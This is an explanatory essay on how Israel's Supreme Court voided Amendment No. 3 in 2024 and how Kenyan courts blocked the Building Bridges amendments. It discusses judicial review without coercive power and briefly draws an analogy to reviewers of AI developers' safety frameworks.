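# Reviewing bodies without coercive power: how courts in Israel and Kenya voided constitutional amendments, and what an AI safety reviewer could rely on

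## Why a court that voids an amendment cannot enforce its own ruling

Courts in a number of countries claim the power to review constitutional amendments, and they occasionally declare one void, which leaves the older text in force. Israel's Supreme Court did so in January 2024, and Kenyan courts stopped a package of amendments in 2021 and 2022. In both countries, the people who wanted the change ran the government, so they, and not the judges, controlled the police, the treasury and the civil service.

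A court that voids an amendment is a reviewer, a body that judges whether a power holder may do what it has done or plans to do. The power holder is the government, president or company whose act is under review, and it also controls the means of carrying out that act. Such a reviewer has no obvious way to make a power holder obey. Power holders often obey anyway, and scholars of law and politics disagree about why.

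### How judges can review a change to the constitution

International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-writing, says in its primer *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (2014) that constitutions need amending because they go out of date, but also need protection from short-sighted or partisan changes. Countries differ widely in how hard they make amendment, and Israel makes it easy. Its constitution consists of statutes known as Basic Laws, and according to *The landscape of constitutional amendments*, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, can generally pass one by simple majority, like any other law. A few sections are harder to change, such as the one on the Knesset's own term, which takes 80 of its 120 votes to extend.

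Alexander Hamilton (1788) argued in *The Federalist 78*, one of a series of essays defending the proposed United States constitution, that judges may void an ordinary statute that conflicts with the constitution. He reasoned that the constitution is the people's commission to legislators, and that an act exceeding it is void, just as an agent cannot bind his employer by exceeding his instructions. Judges follow the later of two conflicting statutes because both come from the same authority, but they follow the constitution over a later statute because the constitution comes from a higher authority.

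This argument does not fit amendments. An amendment has the same rank as the rest of the constitution and came later, so it should prevail under Hamilton's rule that the later of two equal laws wins. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, considers this paradox only apparent and resolves it by applying Hamilton's reasoning one level up. The founders of a constitutional order exercise a power that no earlier rule binds, while the body that later amends the constitution has only a share of that power, delegated by the constitution itself. That body can therefore revise provisions but cannot destroy the basis of its own authority. Many constitutions state such limits explicitly. By Roznai's count, 17% of the world's constitutions between 1789 and 1944 had unamendable provisions, compared with 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013.

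The basic structure doctrine extends the idea to constitutions with no such provision by holding that every constitution has a core that the ordinary amendment procedure cannot change. Its best-known source is *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, which India's Supreme Court decided by seven votes to six on 24 April 1973. According to Sabharwal (2007), writing for the same court in *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu*, the majority found an implied limit in the article that lets Parliament amend the constitution: Parliament may not alter the "basic structure or framework". Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti* reads the majority more narrowly, as forbidding Parliament to destroy or damage the basic structure but allowing lesser changes. Other courts have declined to adopt the doctrine. Tanzania's Court of Appeal, according to International IDEA's *The constitutional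 regulation of the power of courts*, checks only whether an amendment followed the required procedure.

Voiding an amendment strains relations between judges and a government more than voiding a statute does. A government that loses over a statute can still try to amend the constitution, as India's did repeatedly. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that Parliament could not take away fundamental rights even by amendment, and in 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to say that it could. Once judges claim the power to void amendments too, the government loses that option. Parliament responded to *Kesavananda* in 1976 with an amendment declaring that no court could question any amendment on any ground, and the Supreme Court voided that as well in 1980. Each time, judges had inferred the limit from the text, so the government had an argument for resisting in addition to the physical means to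 do so.

### Judgment without force

Hamilton wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to carry out its judgments. He took some comfort in this weakness, since such a judiciary could not threaten liberty on its own, but he also thought the other branches would always be able to overpower or influence it. His remedy was to let judges keep their posts for as long as they behaved well. Secure tenure protects judges from dismissal but does not make anyone carry out their orders, and Hamilton conceded that judges would need unusual courage to resist a violation of the constitution that most of the community wanted.

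The line people quote most often on this subject is one that President Andrew Jackson probably never spoke: "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it." He was supposedly responding to *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), in which the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws did not apply to the Cherokee Nation and ordered a Georgia court to reverse the conviction of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom the state had jailed. According to *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders*, a short history from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, historians believe the remark first appeared in a book of 1864. Goranson (2025), in *now let him enforce it*, a post to a mailing list on the history of phrases, found it in the *New York Tribune* of 27 November 1861, 29 years after the ruling. Vladeck (2025), in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*,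 adds that the remark would have made no sense, because neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case.

The Georgia court refused to follow the order, and the governor vowed to defy it. Jackson could have used federal power against the state but did nothing. He wrote to a friend that the decision was "still born" and that the judges could not coerce Georgia. Worcester left prison in January 1833, though Georgia continued to seize Cherokee land. According to the Federal Judicial Center, he was released because Jackson's administration pressed Georgia to settle. The administration wanted to isolate South Carolina, which had started a separate dispute with the federal government over tariffs.

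### What stands behind an ordinary judgment

Suppose a court orders a builder to repay a customer. If he refuses, an officer can seize money from his bank account or take his van, and if he fights the officer, the police will arrest him. The judge relies on the state to provide this force, and most builders pay because they know the state can use it.

The same arrangement can work against a government if a stronger government stands above it. In 1957 Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, despite a desegregation plan that a federal court had approved. The court ordered him to stop and he withdrew the Guard, but by then a mob had gathered at the school. President Eisenhower, who had been reluctant to step in, enforced the ruling by sending the 101st Airborne Division to escort the students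 inside.

Early in the American Civil War, the army arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered a general to bring Merryman to court and justify his detention, but the general ignored him. Taney then ruled that President Lincoln had no authority to suspend the right to such a hearing, admitted that the military would disregard any further order, and had a copy of his opinion sent to Lincoln, who also ignored it. The ruling went against the national executive, and Taney had no one else to enforce it. American courts still face this difficulty. They can fine or jail people for contempt, but, as the ABA Journal points out, the marshals who enforce such orders belong to the Department of Justice, and so to the executive.

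*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) describes the problem in general terms. It separates the ordinary law that a state applies to private people from law that governs the state itself, which includes both constitutional and international law. Lawyers have long doubted that international law is really law, because no world government exists to enforce it. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that no higher authority exists to enforce constitutional law against a national government either. A constitutional court is part of the government it is trying to bind. James Madison worried about this before the US Supreme Court existed, and called written guarantees "parchment barriers" that majorities in every state had already broken.

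Scholars of international relations have spent decades studying why states keep treaties, and their answers also help explain why governments obey constitutions. Sceptics hold that states mostly agree to what they would have done anyway. Similarly, the US Supreme Court has seldom opposed a dominant national majority, so much of the obedience it receives needs no special explanation. When it did oppose one, over Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the backlash nearly destroyed it. Other scholars see compliance as a long-run bargain, in which a party in office leaves its opponents free to speak because it expects to be in opposition one day. A third group emphasises legitimacy, arguing that officials and citizens come to value the rules or respect a procedure they regard as fair. Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well any of these mechanisms works, but they insist that some obedience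 is real, since popular American presidents leave office at the end of their second term.

They also acknowledge a difference between constitutional and international law that matters for amendments. A state's everyday law cannot work unless people broadly agree on what counts as a valid statute and who holds office, and nothing in international law has quite the same role. A government that ignores a ruling on what its constitution contains may therefore unsettle the rules that make its own statutes and appointments valid. It is unclear how much that risk would influence a cabinet in the middle of a fight with judges.

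Levinson later expanded the argument into a book, *Law for Leviathan* (2024). A review, *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, objects that he still judges law by whether it controls behaviour, and so conflates authority with coercion. The objection has some force here, because a ruling that an amendment is void may require nothing of the government if other judges and officials keep applying the old text. But they have to be willing, and the government may control their pay and careers.

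### Five responses to a ruling

Power holders who lose in court can obey, delay, evade the ruling, refuse outright to comply, or retaliate against the court, so "compliance" is too coarse a term for their responses. *Political Support and Structural Constitutional Law* (Landau, 2016) distinguishes the last three.

| Response | What the power holder does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Does what the ruling requires | Faubus withdraws the National Guard from Central High School (1957) |
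| Delay | Puts off acting, often by asking for more time | The Little Rock school board asks the courts to suspend its desegregation plan, and loses in 1958 |
| Evasion | Reaches the same end by another route | Faubus closes the city's public schools so as not to integrate them |
| Defiance | Openly refuses to treat the ruling as binding | Governor Ross Barnett of Mississippi bars a Black student, James Meredith, from the state university despite a federal court order (1962) |
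| Retaliation | Formally obeys, but acts against the reviewer itself | India's government passes over three senior judges for chief justice a day after *Kesavananda* (1973) |

The Little Rock examples all come from a single dispute. When Governor Faubus withdrew the Guard, he appeared to be obeying a court, but within about a year he had shut the schools.

It can be hard to tell whether a legislature is evading a ruling or obeying it. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce. Congress then passed nearly the same ban, adding findings and a requirement that the gun have some link to interstate commerce. Landau offers this as an example of how easily a legislature can work around a ruling, though Congress had arguably met the judges' objection. He expects evasion where a legislature can achieve the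 same result by several legal means of roughly equal difficulty.

Governments rarely admit to retaliating against judges, so the motive is hard to prove, but it is unusually clear in the Indian case. The Supreme Court Observer's *How many times has the senior-most Judge of the Supreme Court been superseded* describes the appointment of A.N. Ray as an unprecedented departure from convention. Ray had dissented in *Kesavananda*, and the Deccan Herald notes that the three judges passed over for him had all been in the majority.

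Open defiance of courts seems to be the exception. The Federal Judicial Center, admittedly part of the judiciary, finds that Americans have respected judicial decisions in nearly all cases. *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency* (Vanberg 2004) finds it puzzling that courts constrain governments at all, since most constitutional courts have few means of forcing compliance and governing majorities are tempted to evade them. One explanation is that voters value the court and would punish a government that openly ignored it. Another is that a ruling takes effect when the people who must act on it, such as officials and election administrators, follow the court and leave the government with no one to carry out its plan. The most skeptical explanation is that governments obey when they lose little by doing so, and that judges who sense this seldom ask for more.

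Many AI developers now publish a safety framework, in which the company states which risks it will test its models for and what it will do if those risks appear. Another body may review whether the developer has kept to its framework or quietly weakened it. Like a court, this reviewer faces a power holder, but it usually lacks even a court's legal standing. The question is which of a court's supports the reviewer already has, which it lacks, and which someone could give it.

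## Israel: the ruling that restored the reasonableness standard

Israel has never finished writing its constitution. Voters elected its first parliament to draft one, but in June 1950 the parliament instead assigned a committee to prepare it chapter by chapter, each as a separate Basic Law. By 2024 there were 13. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Basic Laws outrank ordinary statutes and that judges can void a statute that conflicts with one. It has since struck down 23 laws or parts of laws, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The HCJ Strikes Back*.

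Despite this higher rank, changing a Basic Law seldom requires a harder procedure than changing an ordinary law. Some changes need 61 votes in the Knesset instead of the usual simple majority, but a governing coalition normally has them. Esther Hayut, the court's president until October 2023, wrote the lead opinion in the January 2024 ruling, *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset* (Hayut 2024). She cites a count of 139 changes to the Basic Laws between 1958 and January 2023; the United States Constitution has 27 amendments. She also cites a survey of 22 Western democracies, all of which require something extra for a constitutional change, such as a two-thirds vote, the consent of a second chamber or a referendum. The Knesset passed its first Basic Law by 96 votes to none after years of work, but the new ones of the past decade passed with only the coalition's votes.

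### What the standard let judges do

The reasonableness standard is a rule of Israeli case law that lets judges cancel a government decision that gravely misweighs the relevant considerations. It came from England, where courts used it against decisions so absurd that no sensible authority could have made them, such as dismissing someone because of her hair colour. In 1980 the Israeli court widened it to cover decisions by ministers who had acted in good faith and considered everything they should, but had weighed those considerations very badly. In 2007, for example, the court overturned a decision to give schools near Gaza only partial protection, because ministers had given the budget too much weight against a real security threat.

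Judges were supposed to step in only in extreme cases. Some judges, including Justice Noam Sohlberg, complained that the wider version of the standard was vague and led courts to substitute their own judgment for the minister's. Gil Limon, the deputy attorney general, told a Knesset committee in 2023 that courts did not often use the standard against the government, but that it strongly affected how ministries prepared their decisions.

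The best-known recent use of the standard concerned Aryeh Deri, leader of the ultra-Orthodox party Shas and a key ally of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Deri had criminal convictions, the latest for tax offences in 2022. In December 2022 the Knesset amended a Basic Law so that he could become a minister, and Netanyahu gave him the interior and health ministries. On 18 January 2023 the court ruled ten to one that the appointment was unreasonable in the extreme, JNS reported. The judges ruled only on the appointment and left the December amendment standing. Even the dissenter, Justice Yosef Elron, thought Netanyahu should first have asked the chairman of the elections committee whether Deri's offences involved "moral turpitude", according to Globes' *Netanyahu fires Deri following High Court ruling* (2023).

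Netanyahu obeyed within four days. The attorney general told him he had to dismiss Deri, but he waited for the Sunday cabinet meeting, which Deri attended. There Netanyahu read out a letter, which The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu fires Arye Deri from Israeli gov't following High Court disqualification* quotes at length. In it he called the ruling unfortunate, accused the judges of ignoring the will of the people, and promised to look for any legal way to bring Deri back. He still gave the judgment as his reason for the dismissal. Other coalition politicians responded by calling for faster legislation to curb the court, as Jeremy Sharon reported in *In bombshell ruling, High Court nixes Shas head Deri from serving*.

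### How Amendment No. 3 passed

On 4 January 2023 the justice minister, Yariv Levin, had already announced a plan to change the committee that selects judges, limit judicial review of the Knesset's laws, alter the role of the government's legal advisers and abolish the reasonableness standard. The coalition started with a bill to give itself a majority on the selection committee. By 27 March the bill had cleared the Knesset's constitution committee, but mass protests had spread, and Netanyahu suspended it that day to allow talks with the opposition. The weekly demonstrations continued, and the fortieth would have been on Saturday 7 October.

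The talks failed. On 20 June Simcha Rothman, who chaired the constitution committee, revived the part of the plan about reasonableness as a separate bill. He introduced it on the committee's behalf, which let it skip several preliminary stages. The Knesset had mostly kept that route for its internal affairs or for matters of wide agreement. The committee's legal advisers proposed narrower versions, including one that would still let individuals challenge decisions about their own cases. Rothman refused, arguing that nobody could draw a workable line between unreasonable and extremely unreasonable decisions. Opponents filed more than 27,000 objections, and the committee voted them down in batches of 20.

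The Knesset passed Amendment No. 3 to Basic Law: The Judiciary on 24 July by 64 votes to none, with the opposition boycotting the vote. The amendment barred every court from considering whether a decision by the government, the prime minister or a minister was reasonable. Courts could still review civil servants' own decisions. The amendment expressly covered appointments and decisions not to use a power. Aeyal Gross's *Did the Israeli Supreme Court Kill the Constitutional Coup?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) links the wording on unused powers to Levin's refusal to convene the committee that selects judges, and the wording on appointments to the government's wish to be able to dismiss the attorney general, who opposed its plan.

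### The hearing, the war and the deadline

Civil society groups, individuals and the Israel Bar Association filed eight petitions against the amendment. Justice David Mintz declined to suspend it in the meantime, so it took effect on 26 July. The attorney general sided with the petitioners, and the government hired other counsel.

Several leading politicians left open whether they would accept a ruling against them. In interviews with American broadcasters after the July vote, Netanyahu would not promise to obey. In early September the Knesset speaker, Amir Ohana, warned that the Knesset would not meekly let the court trample on it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces constitutional crisis in historic High Court hearing* (2023) noted that the court had never struck down a Basic Law and that its power to do so was disputed. All 15 justices sat together for the first time on 12 September, and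 the argument lasted 13 hours, according to Lurie-Pardes (2023).

Less than a month later, Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. Within five days, Benny Gantz brought his centrist party into an emergency government on the condition that no law would advance unless he and Netanyahu both agreed. This condition froze the rest of Levin's plan but left Amendment No. 3 in force.

The judges also had a deadline, because Hayut and Justice Anat Baron had retired in the autumn and Israeli law gives retired judges only a limited time to deliver their pending judgments. In late December, Israeli television reported on a leaked draft that showed an eight-to-seven majority for striking down the amendment. A bill to delay publication did not become law in time, and the court released its judgment, more than 700 pages long, on 1 January 2024. Gross points out that after 16 January the two retired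 judges could no longer have taken part, and without them the vote would have been seven to six for keeping the amendment.

### Whether judges may review a Basic Law

The court had to decide whether it could review the content of a Basic Law and, if so, whether this amendment was invalid. It had partly answered the first question in 2021, in a case about the Basic Law that defines Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. The judges held that the Knesset may not use a Basic Law to deny Israel's core character as a Jewish and democratic state, but did not say whether a court could enforce that limit. Such a limit can exist without a court to enforce it. France's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment to the republican form of government, but its Constitutional Council has declined to review amendments.

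Hayut argued that Israel could not follow France. In most countries a difficult amendment procedure provides much of the constitution's protection, and she thought judges have less reason to intervene where the procedure is harder. In Israel the government usually controls the Knesset, which can rewrite the constitution by an ordinary vote at any time because the drafting has no end date. She also thought Israel could not rely on voters to object, because a Knesset majority could easily change most of the election rules before voters got the chance.

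Hayut reasoned that the people authorized the Knesset to write a constitution for a Jewish and democratic state, so a Basic Law that contradicts that character exceeds the Knesset's authority and never becomes valid. Roznai makes a similar argument about delegated power, but in his version a finished constitution delegates it. Hayut admitted that Israel has no such constitution and therefore could not simply import India's basic structure doctrine. She relied instead on the Declaration of Independence, the existing Basic Laws, other statutes and earlier judgments taken together.

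The government's lawyers also objected that a judgment would not stop a Knesset majority set on destroying democracy. Hayut replied that such damage may come in stages, and that courts can help to halt it before the whole system collapses. Her reply assumes that a government in the early stages still obeys judges, and she did not explain why it would. She added that if the Knesset adopted a demanding procedure for Basic Laws, the court should reconsider whether to review those passed that way.

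Twelve justices accepted the power to review, although some reports say 13. The court's official abstract lists the twelve, and Elron is not among them (*Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset*, trans. Avinoam Sharon, 2024). He objected to judges inventing limits on the Knesset without a written rule, but allowed that there might be a narrow exception for extreme harm to individual rights. Gross counts him in the majority, writing "12 (or in fact 13)". The Israel Democracy Institute gives the vote as twelve to two and treats Elron as not fully ruling out review. Twelve is the better figure, because Elron voted to dismiss the petitions and did not endorse the power that the other justices claimed.

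### Whether this amendment went too far

Eight of the twelve then voted to void the amendment, and four voted to dismiss the petitions. The other three also voted to dismiss them, so the final count was eight to seven.

| Justices | Can the court review a Basic Law? | View of Amendment No. 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hayut, Vogelman, Amit, Barak-Erez, Baron, Grosskopf, Kabub, Ronen | Yes, in extreme cases | Void |
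| Wilner, Stein, Canfy-Steinitz | Yes, in extreme cases | Valid, because it removes only the wider standard of 1980 |
| Kasher | Yes, in extreme cases | Valid, because the harm is real but not grave enough |
| Elron | Perhaps, for extreme harm to individual rights | Too early to judge |
| Sohlberg, Mintz | No | Far from invalid, even if the court had the power |

Hayut rejected the Knesset's suggestion that a Basic Law fails only if it turns Israel into a dictatorship. She asked whether the harm to a core feature of the state was severe enough to shake the foundations of the unfinished constitution, and found such harm to the separation of powers and the rule of law. Ministers still had a legal duty to act reasonably, but nobody could take them to court for breaking it, which the majority described as law without a judge. The ban on such suits covered decisions about a single person's residence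 permit or professional licence as well as broad policy. It also covered the dismissal of officials such as the attorney general and the police chief, and decisions by caretaker governments, which might use public money to win votes just before an election.

Ministers could extend the immunity to decisions normally made by civil servants, because Israeli law lets ministers take over many of the powers that statutes give to those officials. A minister could therefore shield a doubtful decision from review by making it personally. When a legal adviser raised this in committee, Rothman replied that a minister who thought a decision was right should be free to make it.

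The majority depended on reading the amendment literally. Justices Wilner, Stein and Canfy-Steinitz thought it removed only the 1980 version of the standard, and that judges could still cancel arbitrary or irrational decisions. On that reading the amendment did fairly little, and nobody had ever called it undemocratic to want the older, narrower standard back. The Knesset's lawyer proposed this interpretation to save the amendment. Rothman and the government's lawyers told the judges that it was wrong and that the ban covered even extreme unreasonableness. Hayut could therefore say that a milder reading would mean rewriting the text against the declared wishes of its sponsors. The government's position also made it harder for any wavering judge to uphold the amendment in a narrower form.

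### The case against the court

Critics first object that the judges had an interest in the outcome, because the amendment took a power away from courts and a court then ruled that nobody could take it away. Mintz called this an institutional conflict of interest. No written provision gives the court authority over Basic Laws, and the majority could not agree on where that authority came from. Some relied mainly on the Declaration of Independence, others on a section of Basic Law: The Judiciary that lets the court grant relief "for the sake of justice", and Hayut on constitutional history as a whole. A critic named Fainstein, whom JNS interviewed before the ruling, called the reasoning circular because the court was citing its own earlier assertions. He also predicted that the judges would claim this authority but leave the amendment in place, but they voided it.

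Sohlberg took the objection further, arguing that neither law nor judges could settle the dispute between the Knesset and the court over which of them had the last word. The government's lawyers added that Israel would be the only country where judges reviewed constitutional amendments without either an unamendable clause or a complete constitution to guide them. Voters can replace the Knesset but not the judges. The amendment had also been in force for only about five months, and no court had yet interpreted it, so its worst effects were still predictions. Elron feared that striking it down could do many times more harm to Israel's constitutional foundations than leaving it in place.

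The court voided the amendment by eight votes to seven, and two of the eight came from judges who had already retired. Sohlberg argued that if judges could void a Basic Law at all, they should need something close to consensus. Mintz thought the narrow margin was evidence against the claim that the amendment dealt democracy a mortal blow.

Hayut answered Sohlberg that a statute lets a simple majority of judges decide, and that the court could not enact a special voting rule for itself. This is legally correct but does not answer Mintz's point. By her own test, a Basic Law has to contradict Israel's core character on its face, and seven of 15 experienced judges should not have missed something so plain. The division is less damaging than it looks, though, because three of the seven voted as they did because they thought the amendment covered much less. Justice Ruth Ronen responded to the charge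 of self-interest by pointing out that the government also had a conflict, since it had used its control of the Knesset to free itself from review. Both conflicts were real, and Israel had no third body, such as a second chamber or a referendum, to refer the dispute to.

### A milder remedy two days later

On 3 January 2024 the court decided another Basic Law case, by six votes to five. In March 2023, while Netanyahu was on trial, the Knesset had changed the rules for declaring a prime minister incapable of serving. Under the new rules only the prime minister could make the declaration, unless large majorities of both the cabinet and the Knesset did so on medical grounds. The coalition wanted to prevent the attorney general from declaring Netanyahu incapable because of the conflict of interest his trial created, although she denied that she intended to.

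The majority held that the Knesset had misused its power to write Basic Laws, because the amendment served one man's immediate interests despite its general wording. This fault, unlike the one in Amendment No. 3, concerns whether a rule belongs in a constitution at all, and a rule tailored to a sitting prime minister does not. The judges could therefore correct the fault without voiding the amendment. They read it as taking effect with the next Knesset, so it would protect future prime ministers but not, for the time being, Netanyahu.

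The court had used mild remedies for this fault before. In 2017 and 2021, after the Knesset temporarily changed Basic Laws to get around budget rules, the court let the changes stand but warned that it would not accept similar ones in future. Hayut also considered postponing Amendment No. 3, but she rejected this because the harm came from the amendment's content, which a later start date would not have changed.

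### What the government said and did

Levin responded to the 1 January judgment by accusing the judges of damaging national unity in wartime. He said the ruling would not deter the government, which would nonetheless act with restraint while the fighting continued. Ohana said that the court plainly had no authority to void a Basic Law, but that the matter should wait until after the war. After the incapacity judgment, Levin again complained about the timing and, as ch10.co.il's *Who has confidence in the High Court?* reports, said that an elected prime minister is replaced at the ballot box, not by a judgment. Both men disputed the court's decision, but neither announced that the government would treat Amendment No. 3 as still in force.

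The government did not pass the amendment again either. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the court, since the agreement with Gantz already blocked contested legislation and the Israel Democracy Institute noted that public attention was on the war. The Deri ruling is better evidence that the government obeyed the court, because it required Netanyahu, in peacetime, to do something he visibly did not want to do. The January 2024 judgment required nothing comparable of him, and it came two and a half years before his cabinet openly defied a different court order. Levin, meanwhile, kept refusing to convene the committee that could fill the seats Hayut and Baron had left empty.

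## Kenya: three courts and the Building Bridges amendments

Israel's Supreme Court voided an amendment already in force. Kenyan judges stopped a package of amendments before voters could approve it, first in the High Court in May 2021, then in the Court of Appeal that August, and finally in the Supreme Court on 31 March 2022. Unlike Israel, Kenya has a single written constitution, adopted by referendum in 2010, with a demanding procedure for changing it. Hayut thought judges had less reason to review amendments where the procedure is harder. The Kenyan courts disagreed on that point, but all three found the package unconstitutional.

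### The pact behind the package

The package grew out of the August 2017 presidential election, in which President Uhuru Kenyatta defeated Raila Odinga, the main opposition leader. The Supreme Court annulled the result because of irregularities. It was the first top court in Africa to annul a presidential election, according to the Judiciary of Kenya's *The Supreme Court of Kenya* (2022). Odinga boycotted the repeat vote in October, so Kenyatta won it, but the country remained tense. In March 2018 the two men publicly reconciled, which Kenyans call "the handshake".

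That May, Kenyatta appointed a task force of 14 members and two joint secretaries to recommend ways to build national unity, according to the Katiba Institute's *BBI Consolidated Judgment*. In January 2020 he appointed a steering committee with the same members to propose changes to the law, including the constitution. Its report became a bill containing 74 constitutional amendments, which Kenyans know as the Building Bridges Initiative, or BBI.

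The bill would have created a prime minister, two deputy prime ministers and an official leader of the opposition. The Standard (2021) reported that it would also have raised the number of constituencies from 290 to 360. The bill would have increased the counties' guaranteed share of national revenue from 15% to 35% and set up an ombudsman to hear complaints about judges. Some judges later described parts of the bill as sweeteners for the county assemblies, whose approval it needed.

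Kenyatta could not run for a third term in 2022, and observers speculated that he wanted to become prime minister. Odinga intended to run for president again, and the new posts would have given him more to offer coalition partners. William Ruto, the deputy president, had expected Kenyatta to back him as his successor and stood to lose from the changes. His allies campaigned against the bill.

Supporters of the bill also had a serious argument, that sharing out offices could lower the stakes of the next election. Kenyan parties tend to follow ethnic lines, and the loser of a presidential election gets almost nothing. Migai Akech, a law professor who filed a brief with the Supreme Court, argued that this system had helped make the 2013 and 2017 elections so divisive. Sharing out offices can also benefit the politicians who agree to it, so their motives are hard to determine, and the High Court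 and the Court of Appeal mostly avoided trying to do so.

### The route through a million signatures

Kenya's constitution has two amendment routes. Under Article 256, Parliament can pass an amendment with two-thirds of the members of each house. Article 257 lets citizens propose an amendment through a popular initiative. On either route, Article 255 requires a referendum if the change affects any of ten protected matters. The Kenya Law Reform Commission's *255. Amendment of this Constitution* lists these matters, which include the Bill of Rights, the president's term of office, the independence of the judiciary, the functions of Parliament and the structure of the counties.

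Under the text in the Kenya Law Reform Commission's *257. Amendment by popular initiative*, and the rules on assent in ICT Policy Africa's *Constitution of Kenya, 2010* (2010), a popular initiative on a protected matter goes through these steps:

1. The promoters write a draft bill and collect the signatures of at least one million registered voters.
2. The Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission, which runs Kenya's elections, verifies the signatures.
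3. The commission sends the bill to the 47 county assemblies, which have three months to consider it.
4. If a majority of the assemblies approve, the bill goes to Parliament, where it needs a simple majority of the members of each house.
5. The president asks the commission to hold a referendum within 90 days.
6. The amendment passes if most voters support it and turnout reaches 20% of registered voters in at least half of the counties. The president then has 30 days to sign it.

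This route is longer than the parliamentary one, but the bill needs only half of Parliament instead of two-thirds, and if either house rejects it, the proposal still goes to a referendum. The High Court and the Court of Appeal also held that neither Parliament nor the county assemblies may alter the text of a popular initiative, so its drafters have more control over it than the sponsors of an ordinary bill have over theirs. A president with a finished package and a well-funded campaign has good reasons to prefer this route.

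Two politicians, one from each camp, were the official promoters of the BBI bill. The commission accepted the signatures, and most county assemblies approved the text quickly. Daniel Musinga, the president of the Court of Appeal, later noted that one assembly had approved it within 48 hours. Both houses of Parliament had passed the bill by 11 May 2021, so only the referendum and the president's signature remained.

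### The High Court: the people must repeat the process of 2010

Two days later, five High Court judges ruled unanimously against the bill in *Ndii & others v Attorney General & others* (2021). They had heard eight petitions together, including one from the economist David Ndii.

The judges began with Kenya's constitutional history. Kenya became independent in 1963 with a constitution that restrained the president, but politicians amended it so often that by the end of 1980 the country was effectively an authoritarian state. Kenyan lawyers call these frequent changes "hyper-amendment". The 2010 constitution came out of years of public consultation. It does not expressly make any clause unamendable, but the judges concluded from its history and design that Kenyans had meant to protect its basic structure from gradual destruction.

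Like Roznai, the court distinguished the power to make a constitution from the lesser power to amend one. Parliament can make some changes by itself and others together with voters in a referendum. Only the people, using their power to make a constitution, can alter its basic structure. The judges held that the people exercise this power in four steps: civic education, public participation, debate in an assembly elected for the purpose, and a referendum.

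India's doctrine lets judges forbid an amendment altogether. The Kenyan version would in principle have allowed any change, provided the people repeated something like the process that produced the 2010 constitution. This partly answers the complaint that unelected judges are overruling the public. In practice the difference may be small, because the constitution has no procedure for convening a constituent assembly, and the requirement would have worked much like a veto until someone created one.

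The court also defined the basic structure very broadly, as the core of the preamble, all 18 chapters and all six schedules. It accepted that not every clause was protected but declined to list the ones that were, so a government drafting an amendment would have struggled to predict which procedure applied. The judges wrote little about how most of the 74 amendments would damage the basic structure, which made their use of the doctrine rather abstract.

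The judges' other main reason was that popular initiatives belong to private citizens, and they held that this one was really the president's. Kenyatta had created both committees through the government gazette, which undercut the argument that he was acting as a private citizen. The constitution also gives the president a part in sending an amendment to a referendum, so he would have had an official role in handling his own proposal. The judges added that he could still propose amendments in Parliament through the attorney general.

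Afronomicslaw's *The BBI Consolidated High Court of Kenya Judgment* (2021) sets out the court's many other orders. The court held that people could bring civil suits against a sitting president for breaching the constitution, and that Kenyatta had personally breached the constitution's chapter on leadership and integrity. It also held that the commission had too few members to act lawfully and needed to register voters nationwide before any referendum. The judges permanently barred the commission from taking the bill any further.

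### The Court of Appeal: agreement with more dissent

A seven-judge bench of the Court of Appeal upheld most of this on 20 August 2021. The judges voted on each issue separately, although JURIST's *Kenya appellate court affirms high court judgment invalidating constitutional amendment bill* gives the vote as five to two. According to the orders in Nation's *BBI*, all seven agreed that the bill was unconstitutional and that a president cannot start a popular initiative. Six thought the basic structure doctrine applied in Kenya, five thought it limited the power to amend, and only four endorsed all four steps.

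The state's lawyers had argued that a president facing a hostile Parliament should be able to use the popular initiative in Article 257 to take his proposals to the voters instead. Judge Patrick Kiage replied that the drafters of the 2010 constitution had wanted presidents to face such obstacles, because unchecked presidents had ruined the previous constitution. He also doubted that a referendum was much of a safeguard, since political elites have often used referendums to get approval for choices they had already made.

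The court set aside three of the High Court's orders. It removed the finding that Kenyatta had personally violated the constitution and the declaration that his steering committee was an unlawful body. It also voted four to three to drop the requirement that voters receive a separate question on each amendment. These changes made the judgment less of a personal rebuke to the president, but the order against the commission remained.

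### The Supreme Court: a narrower reason for the same result

The Supreme Court rejected the basic structure doctrine by six votes to one. Chief Justice Martha Koome agreed with the lower courts about hyper-amendment, but thought the drafters had already dealt with it by adding the referendum, the county vote and the other hurdles. India needed the doctrine because its Parliament could amend the constitution without asking voters. She held that Kenya's lower courts had invented a procedure without identifying any gap for it to fill. Nation's *Supreme Court puts a final end to BBI* quotes her as saying they had "amended the Constitution by judicial craft".

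She could also point out that 21 earlier attempts to amend the 2010 constitution had failed (Suteu 2022, *The BBI Judgment*). But those attempts did not have the president and the main opposition leader behind them. The BBI bill did, and it passed through the county assemblies and Parliament without much difficulty. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence of how well the hurdles work against a united political elite.

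The majority also argued, less convincingly, that the doctrine is not one of the general rules of international law that Kenya's constitution incorporates. Ombati, writing in the Nairobi Law Monthly, objects that Kenyan courts regularly borrow foreign legal ideas without asking whether those ideas belong to international law. He also thinks that rejecting the doctrine will invite more amendments. Suteu is less sure that the doctrine would have helped, because politicians could manipulate the High Court's four steps too. Even with its public consultation, the 2010 constitution needed agreement among political leaders to succeed.

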